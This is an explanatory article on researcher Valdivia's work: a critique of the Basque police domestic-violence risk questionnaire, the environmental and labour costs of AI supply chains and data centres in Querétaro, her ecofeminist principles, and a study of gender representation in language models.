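Police in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, ask women who report a violent partner a set of 20 questions, known by its Spanish initials, EPV. The first is whether the victim or the aggressor is an immigrant. A chief inspector, Oskar Fernandez, told AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, for its report *Basque Country* that "immigrant" means someone from a non-Western culture. A French person wouldn't count. There seems to be no list of countries, so each officer decides.

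In the 2022 preprint *Judging the algorithm*, Valdivia, Cari Hyde-Vaamonde and Julián García Marcos examined how psychologists had built the questionnaire. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2024. Hyde-Vaamonde is a legal scholar at King's, and García Marcos was a judge in the Basque courts.

The psychologists started with 1,081 men whose partners had reported them in 2005 and 2006. Police classed 269 of the cases as severe and 812 as less severe. The psychologists compared the two groups on 58 questions and kept the 20 that best separated them. In the original version each "yes" scored one point, and they proposed treating a score of 10 as high risk. The results for three possible cut-offs, some of them worked out from rounded percentages, are:

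| Cut-off | Severe cases caught | Severe cases missed | Less severe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 175 | about 94 | about 284 |
| 10 | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 12 | about 78 | about 191 | about 49 |

At the chosen cut-off, the questionnaire missed 52 percent of the severe cases. The designers called this a reasonable balance between missed cases and false alarms. Valdivia and colleagues objected that the two errors aren't equally bad, because a woman whose case is missed may die. They also pointed out that the overall accuracy of 73.1 percent is misleading because most cases are not severe, so labelling every case "not severe" would have been right 75.1 percent of the time.

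It is more useful for a judge to know how often a low score is wrong. Of the 801 men below the cut-off, 140 (17.5 percent) were severe cases, compared with 24.9 percent of all 1,081 men, so a low score was only mildly reassuring.

The psychologists produced these figures by testing the questions on the same cases they had used to choose them, which usually makes a tool look more accurate than it is. But "severe" was a police officer's classification at the time of the complaint, and nobody tracked what happened to the women afterwards. A missed case is therefore one where the score differed from the officer's classification, not necessarily one where it failed to predict an attack.

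The paper's treatment of nationality is weaker. Immigrants made up 35.7 percent of the severe group and 25.9 percent of the other. The paper contrasts these shares with national figures for 2008, when foreigners committed 36.8 percent of killings of women by partners. That is very close to the share in the severe group, so the comparison does not suggest that the Basque police had exaggerated the share of immigrants in that group.

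### What the judge sees

The police send the score to court with their report. Spanish law requires the judge to assess the danger personally before issuing a restraining order, and some judges have an hour to decide. The judge quoted in the paper had tried repeatedly, without success, to find out what the scores were based on. He also worried that a defence lawyer could use a low score against the victim.

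The main example was a woman the authors call María. Her ex-husband walked around her home and rang the bell, and she and her daughter suffered psychologically. The questionnaire rated the risk as low. The authors say it doesn't consider stalking, but its third question is about recent harassment. The guide's examples for that question are phone calls, messages and pressure on children. In the original version, even a "yes" would have added only one point.

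García Marcos told AlgorithmWatch a nearly identical story about one of his own cases, so the judge in the paper is probably its co-author. The case is good evidence that the questionnaire can miss something important, but it doesn't show a judge deferring to it, because he granted the protection order.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Valdivia and colleagues cite a study in Virginia, where risk scores made judges more comfortable being lenient with the lowest-risk sex offenders. AlgorithmWatch mentions research in which judges mostly ignored the algorithm. Police may defer to algorithms more than judges do. With VioGén, the system used in most of Spain, police keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases, according to Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. That figure doesn't show how many of those scores they should have changed.

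Valdivia and colleagues had several other concerns about the score as evidence:

- Officers must judge things like "very intense jealousy", which they reported in 76.6 percent of severe cases and 55.9 percent of the others.
- In the revised version, averages fill in for missing answers, and nobody tells the judge.
- "Low risk" means low among men already reported for violence, which a judge could easily mistake for no risk.

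The researchers recommended training everyone who uses such scores, including judges, who should understand that a score can be wrong and can't replace their own assessment. They also wanted the Basque government to review the tool, and independent experts from several disciplines to assess it urgently.

### The reply

Ismael Loinaz replied in the same journal with *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025). He helped write the 2010 revision of the questionnaire, so he has a stake as well as expertise. He objected that the 52 percent comes from a pilot version, and that the critics ignored the current cut-offs, the question weights and how police manage risk. He also objected to their reliance on a single judge, when research shows that such tools do better than personal opinion.

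He is right about the version. The current questionnaire has a maximum of 48 points, according to the chief inspector. According to the paper, the revision scores each question from 0 to 2, but 20 questions scored that way could total only 40. A score above 10 now means medium risk, above 18 high and above 24 severe. Officers can raise the rating but not lower it. The old error rate therefore can't be applied to the current system, which could be better or worse.

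The revision also partly addresses the complaint about subjective questions. *Severe Intimate Partner Violence Risk Prediction Scale-Revised*, the 2010 paper, reports a correlation of 0.73 between different people's ratings, which its authors considered acceptable. Two officers could still score the same man quite differently.

Loinaz argued that the harm to an accused man is usually temporary, whereas managing the risk can save a woman's life. This is a good defence of false alarms, but the critics worried mainly about missed cases. He accepted that the reports sent to court could be better and that judges need training.

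Fernandez defended the tool by telling AlgorithmWatch that no woman under police protection had been murdered since 2011. But the tool's rating helps decide who gets protection, so the claim might not cover a woman wrongly rated as low risk. Twenty women were murdered in the region between 2011 and 2020, and the official statistics don't record whether they had protection.

The AI Act might eventually require a fuller evaluation. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classifies VioGén as probably high-risk, because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The Basque questionnaire has the same purpose, though its operators could argue that adding up points from 20 questions isn't AI. A proper test would compare the ratings since 2013 with what later happened to the women. Fernandez said his force doesn't even keep count of how often officers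 raise a score.

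## What does Valdivia study at Oxford now?

Valdivia now studies the AI supply chain and its effects on the people who live along it. Her Turing-funded workshop on climate change and AI was an early sign of this interest. In May 2023 she brought the environment into her work on borders with *Smoke And Mirrors of the Eco-Politics of Biometrics at the Border*, a post for Oxford's Border Criminologies blog. She argued that any estimate of the environmental impact of biometrics should cover the whole lifecycle, from the mines to the dumps where old scanners end up.

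She also warned that "sustainable" biometrics could become a distraction. A fingerprint database that ran entirely on solar power would still help governments restrict where people can seek asylum, and she wanted critics to concentrate on the laws behind it. Her research on AI, by contrast, focuses mainly on environmental damage. The two positions mostly fit together, because cleaner machines wouldn't change an asylum law, while the use of resources directly harms a village that loses its water.

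### From the mine to the scrapheap

In *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024), Valdivia took her main term, "supply chain capitalism", from the anthropologist Anna Tsing. Tsing used it for chains of subcontractors, such as the suppliers of Walmart and Nike, that are legally independent but must submit to the discipline of the whole chain. Valdivia applied it to the companies and workers that extract, ship and manufacture what AI needs, write its software and label its data.

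She started with Nvidia, the leading designer of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and so suit the training of AI models. Nvidia has no chip factories and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its designs. Nvidia's 2022 report on conflict minerals lists 259 companies as sources of gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. GPUs also contain a lot of copper and silicon. In *Follow the Thing*, Valdivia (2026) traced the silicon to very pure quartz from places such as Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

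Valdivia's evidence on mining is indirect. Reports on conflict minerals generally name smelters and refiners, so a listed country may be where a company processed the metal rather than where it was mined. She also cites a study of mines on Indigenous and peasant land, but it covers minerals for the energy transition. Some of the same metals are used in chips, but also in cars, cables and solar panels. She shows that AI depends on industries that do serious damage, but not how much AI adds to it.

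Chip factories need a great deal of water, and during a drought in 2021 Taiwan's government gave them priority over farmers. Valdivia cites research on 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers, whose water use grew by 6.1 percent a year between 2015 and 2020, or about 34 percent in total. Their greenhouse gas emissions grew by 7.5 percent a year, or about 44 percent in total. These companies make all sorts of electronics, and the period ended before ChatGPT existed, so the figures illustrate the effects of growing chip production rather than those of generative AI.

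At the other end of the chain, a GPU lasts three to five years. Recovering its minerals is usually too expensive, so most GPUs end up in incinerators or dumps, and a researcher has found some in Accra, Ghana. Valdivia repeats an estimate that AI's electronic waste could grow a thousandfold by 2030. That is the worst case, since the underlying estimate is that the waste could grow from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, or about 150 to 960 times as much.

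She also compared wages along the chain. A miner in Brazil earns about €5 an hour, a data labeller less than €2 and an engineer at OpenAI €75. She took these figures from a quick online search, but the gap is so large that better data probably wouldn't change the point.

Valdivia follows the whole supply chain because research on algorithmic harm has mostly looked at what a system does to the people it scores or classifies. A chatbot that treated every user equally would need just as much copper and water as a biased one. Companies also leave gaps when they report only on their own stage of the chain. Nvidia, for example, publishes its carbon emissions but gives no detailed figures for the mining behind its GPUs.

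### Data centres in Querétaro

Valdivia did her own fieldwork on data centres, but relied mostly on company reports and other people's research for mining, chips and waste. Her British Academy grant paid for an 18-month investigation that combined interviews and digital methods with ethnographic research in Chile and Mexico, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind the Algorithmic Code* (2024). She spent three months in Mexico, where she visited data centres and interviewed 16 people, including company staff, environmental activists and residents.

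Valdivia went to the state of Querétaro, which had 10 data centres in operation and plans for 18 more. The state already had car and aerospace factories and is two hours' drive from Mexico City. The local government was so keen on data centres that it gave formerly public land to a data centre company. Some of the centres only stored data, and Valdivia found it almost impossible to learn which customers the others served.

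In late October 2023 she came across a protest outside the city hall. People from Maconí, an Indigenous community in the mountains about 150 km away, had walked for five days to demand water. In 2006 the local government had asked to take water from their springs, promising drinking water and better infrastructure in return. It then built Acueducto II, a 123 km pipeline that carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city and its industrial parks. Seventeen years later the community still didn't have its drinking water, and the springs were drying up. A resident called Juan described a four-hour journey every day to bring back 10 or 20 litres. (Valdivia's conclusion puts it at eight hours or more, without explaining the difference.)

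This is strong evidence that a government broke its promise, but much weaker evidence against data centres. Juan blamed a lack of rain and a mine. The agreement also predates the data centres, which reached Querétaro only around 2020, according to The New York Times' *Desde México hasta Irlanda, crece la indignación por el frenesí mundial* (2025). Valdivia cites a local group's finding that industry's share of water use rose from 4 percent in 2003 to 40 percent in 2018, but that rise came before the data centres, so factories must have caused it.

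Valdivia couldn't find out how much water the data centres use. The New York Times reported that a single data centre can use more than 500,000 gallons a day. That is about 0.7 million cubic metres a year, or 1.4 percent of what the pipeline carries. If all 28 existing and planned centres used that much, they would need about 39 percent of the pipeline's water. But Microsoft told the newspaper that it uses very little water there. The people of Maconí can't tell which is closer to the truth, and this is the best argument for Valdivia's demand that companies publish their figures.

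The water used by chip factories also supports her case for looking beyond data centres. In its 2022 sustainability report, TSMC reported using 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, or about 95 million a year. This is nearly twice the flow of Acueducto II, though TSMC makes chips for many things besides AI.

There is a similar dispute about electricity. Microsoft said its complex draws up to 12.6 megawatts, roughly what 50,000 Mexican homes use, and that it had found no sign that it had contributed to blackouts or water shortages. More than a dozen residents told The New York Times that both had worsened. Mexico's power company blamed recent outages on lightning and stray animals. The newspaper conceded that linking any one data centre to a local shortage is hard.

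Secrecy makes this research harder. Alejandro Sterling, Querétaro's director of industrial development, said he had signed confidentiality agreements that required him to withhold information from communities and even from the electricity company. His account backs up Valdivia's comment in the same report that government support around the world has helped technology companies build with little accountability.

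In *Thirsty forests and expansive droughts* (2025), Valdivia and a co-author compared the effects of large data centres on non-human life in Querétaro and in Quilicura, Chile. They concluded that the industry's projects to offset the damage don't deliver the promised benefits. The number of data centre projects in Chile rose from six in 2017 to 66 in 2026, according to Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026). But AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* (2024) reported that Google and Amazon had reworked their plans in the region.

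According to the Pulitzer Center, Valdivia's fieldwork in Mexico and Marina Otero Verzier's research in Chile helped journalists choose sites for an investigation that covered Querétaro, Santiago and Aragón in Spain. The reporters found the same secrecy in all three places, and sometimes shell companies.

### Seven principles

Valdivia (2025), in *Data Ecofeminism*, moved from describing the damage to proposing how people should build AI instead. Ecofeminism is a movement that traces the domination of women and the exploitation of nature to a common cause. It took shape in the United States after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where Microsoft announced plans in 2024 to reopen a reactor. Valdivia built on *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, and added these principles:

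- Examine the climate emergency and the power structures behind it.
- Consider the physical materials and supply chains that digital technology depends on.
- Publish environmental figures, and bring them down.
- Give priority to "frugal" computing, which uses less energy and material.
- Build digital infrastructure under public leadership.
- Protect shared resources, both natural and digital, and support mutual aid.
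- Value Indigenous knowledge, including philosophies that don't regard nature as a resource.

The call for published figures is the easiest to act on. A 2023 EU directive requires the European Commission to set up a public database on data centres, with national totals rather than figures for each site. Valdivia filed a freedom-of-information request for it, and the Commission replied that the database wasn't public yet. Even when it is, villagers won't be able to use it to find out what the data centre next door uses. She also wants companies to report water and waste alongside carbon, because cutting the carbon emissions of training a model may increase water use.

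Valdivia is sometimes careless with figures herself. She attributes a 40 percent rise in Microsoft's emissions between 2020 and 2023 to ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain a rise that began two years earlier.

Frugal computing is more controversial because it involves "degrowth", a planned reduction in the use of energy and resources. Valdivia doesn't think more efficient data centres are enough because of the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something once it becomes efficient that total consumption goes up. She treats the paradox as a general rule, but it depends on demand and needs evidence in each case. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each answer, total energy use rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers.

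The paradox is also a problem for part of her own remedy. She recommends small models that perform as well as large ones, but these are cheaper to run, so people might run them more. Small models would reliably reduce the total only if growth were also limited. She does call for fewer chips and data centres, which would limit growth, but she doesn't say who would set the limit or which uses of AI would have to stop.

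### Efficiency, growth and local benefits

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had developed a model for about $6 million, when Meta's Llama 3 had cost $61.6 million. Nvidia lost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Valdivia took this as a sign that efficiency threatens companies whose profits depend on selling more hardware. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If that holds for computing, DeepSeek was little threat to Nvidia. So far the evidence seems to support the paradox. Months after the crash, the bank UBS still expected companies to spend $375 billion on data centres in 2025 and $500 billion in 2026.

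People who use AI can fairly reply that each use takes very little water. Valdivia points out that training Llama 3 took 22 million litres, as much as an average person in England and Wales uses in 424 years. Her arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the figure seem bigger than it is. That much water would flow through Acueducto II in about four hours. Divided among 100 million users, it is 220 millilitres each, about a glass.

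Although use per person is low, the totals are growing quickly and the burden falls on particular places. Data centres use over 20 percent of Ireland's electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015, and the authorities have restricted new ones around Dublin because of the risk to the power supply. The International Energy Agency projects that by 2035 the world's data centres will use about as much electricity as India. A glass of water per user, trivial in a wet region with a good supply, matters much more if it all comes from one aquifer during a drought.

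Technology companies also say that data centres bring jobs and investment. Valdivia answers that most of the jobs are in construction, and that a finished data centre needs only a few engineers and a small security team. This is plausible, but her source for the claim that data centres do little to reduce unemployment is a trade magazine's opinion article about labour shortages. She would need employment figures from before and after a data centre opened. Tax revenue could be a bigger benefit than jobs, but many governments attract data centres with tax breaks.

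Some governments are starting to set conditions for data centres. In August 2026, Spain's digital ministry proposed requiring them to use newly built renewable power and meet standards for energy efficiency and water use (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The requirement for new power is sensible, since a data centre that buys existing wind power may leave other customers with gas. The proposal would address some of Valdivia's complaints about data centres, but such rules don't cover the mines or the dumps.

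According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Valdivia spoke to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in January 2026 about data centres and their energy use, and in May she commented for the Catalan outlet 3cat on the European Commission's plan for four very large data centres to secure Europe's digital sovereignty. These are presumably among the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) describes as having the power of more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The plan puts two of her principles in conflict, because she wants Europe to depend less on American companies and also to build fewer data centres.

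She is writing a book on AI supply chains for Bristol University Press. The Oxford Internet Institute describes her research as a study of the trade-off between AI's environmental harms and its social benefits. Her papers so far discuss the harms at length and the benefits very little, so the book will need to cover both to weigh one against the other. *Data Ecofeminism* criticises military uses of AI but takes no position on catastrophic risk.

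### Gender in language models

Valdivia also still audits algorithms. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), Franziska Sofia Hafner, Valdivia and Luc Rocher, all at Oxford, tested how 16 models represent gender. They examined what a model treats as a gender, whereas most research on gender bias looks for stereotypes, such as a link between "woman" and "homemaker". They drew on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that language helps to create the categories of gender as well as describing them.

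They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability it assigned to each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (an Indigenous North American term). They did this for ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female. For comparison, they tried 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen". In a second test, the sentence began with a gender, as in "The person who is nonbinary has", and the endings were 110 illnesses.

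The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral, with 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). No model ever gave any other ending a higher probability than both "a man" and "a woman". One T5 model consistently gave the other five terms lower probabilities than the random nouns. Larger models linked gender to sex more strongly. The score for this link rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 3.22 in Mixtral, one of the largest, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

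The published formula for that score seems to contain a mistake. It takes the logarithm of one expected ending's probability and subtracts the logarithms of all six others. A model that gave all seven endings equal probability would therefore get a positive score, although the researchers say that a positive score shows a conventional view of gender. The scores they report are too small to have come from this formula, so they probably averaged the six other endings in their calculation. The finding about model size doesn't depend on the formula alone, because the two largest models chose the conventional ending for all ten characteristics.

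How worrying this is depends on what people use the models for. A good predictor of text will put "a man" after "prostate" because that is what people usually write, so a stronger link is partly a sign of a better model. Hafner and colleagues are more concerned about a medical system that assumes a patient's anatomy from their gender, which could harm a transgender woman who has a prostate. The comparison with random nouns is less convincing. A model may give "genderfluid" a low probability simply because the word is rare, and still represent its meaning well.

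In the second test, the models associated transgender and nonbinary people with mental illness more than with physical illness. The researchers fear that a medical system might attribute a patient's physical symptoms to their mental health, as doctors have often done with women. They didn't compare the associations with actual rates of illness, so some may reflect real differences in health. Even so, using a group's average to explain one person's chest pain would be dangerous.

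Hafner and colleagues argued that work on bias has to go beyond aligning models with existing human preferences, because those preferences may reflect the same narrow view of gender. They recommended drawing on gender studies throughout a model's development. Their experiment measured the probabilities of single phrases in older, openly available models, so researchers would still need to test whether today's chatbots make these mistakes when they talk to patients.
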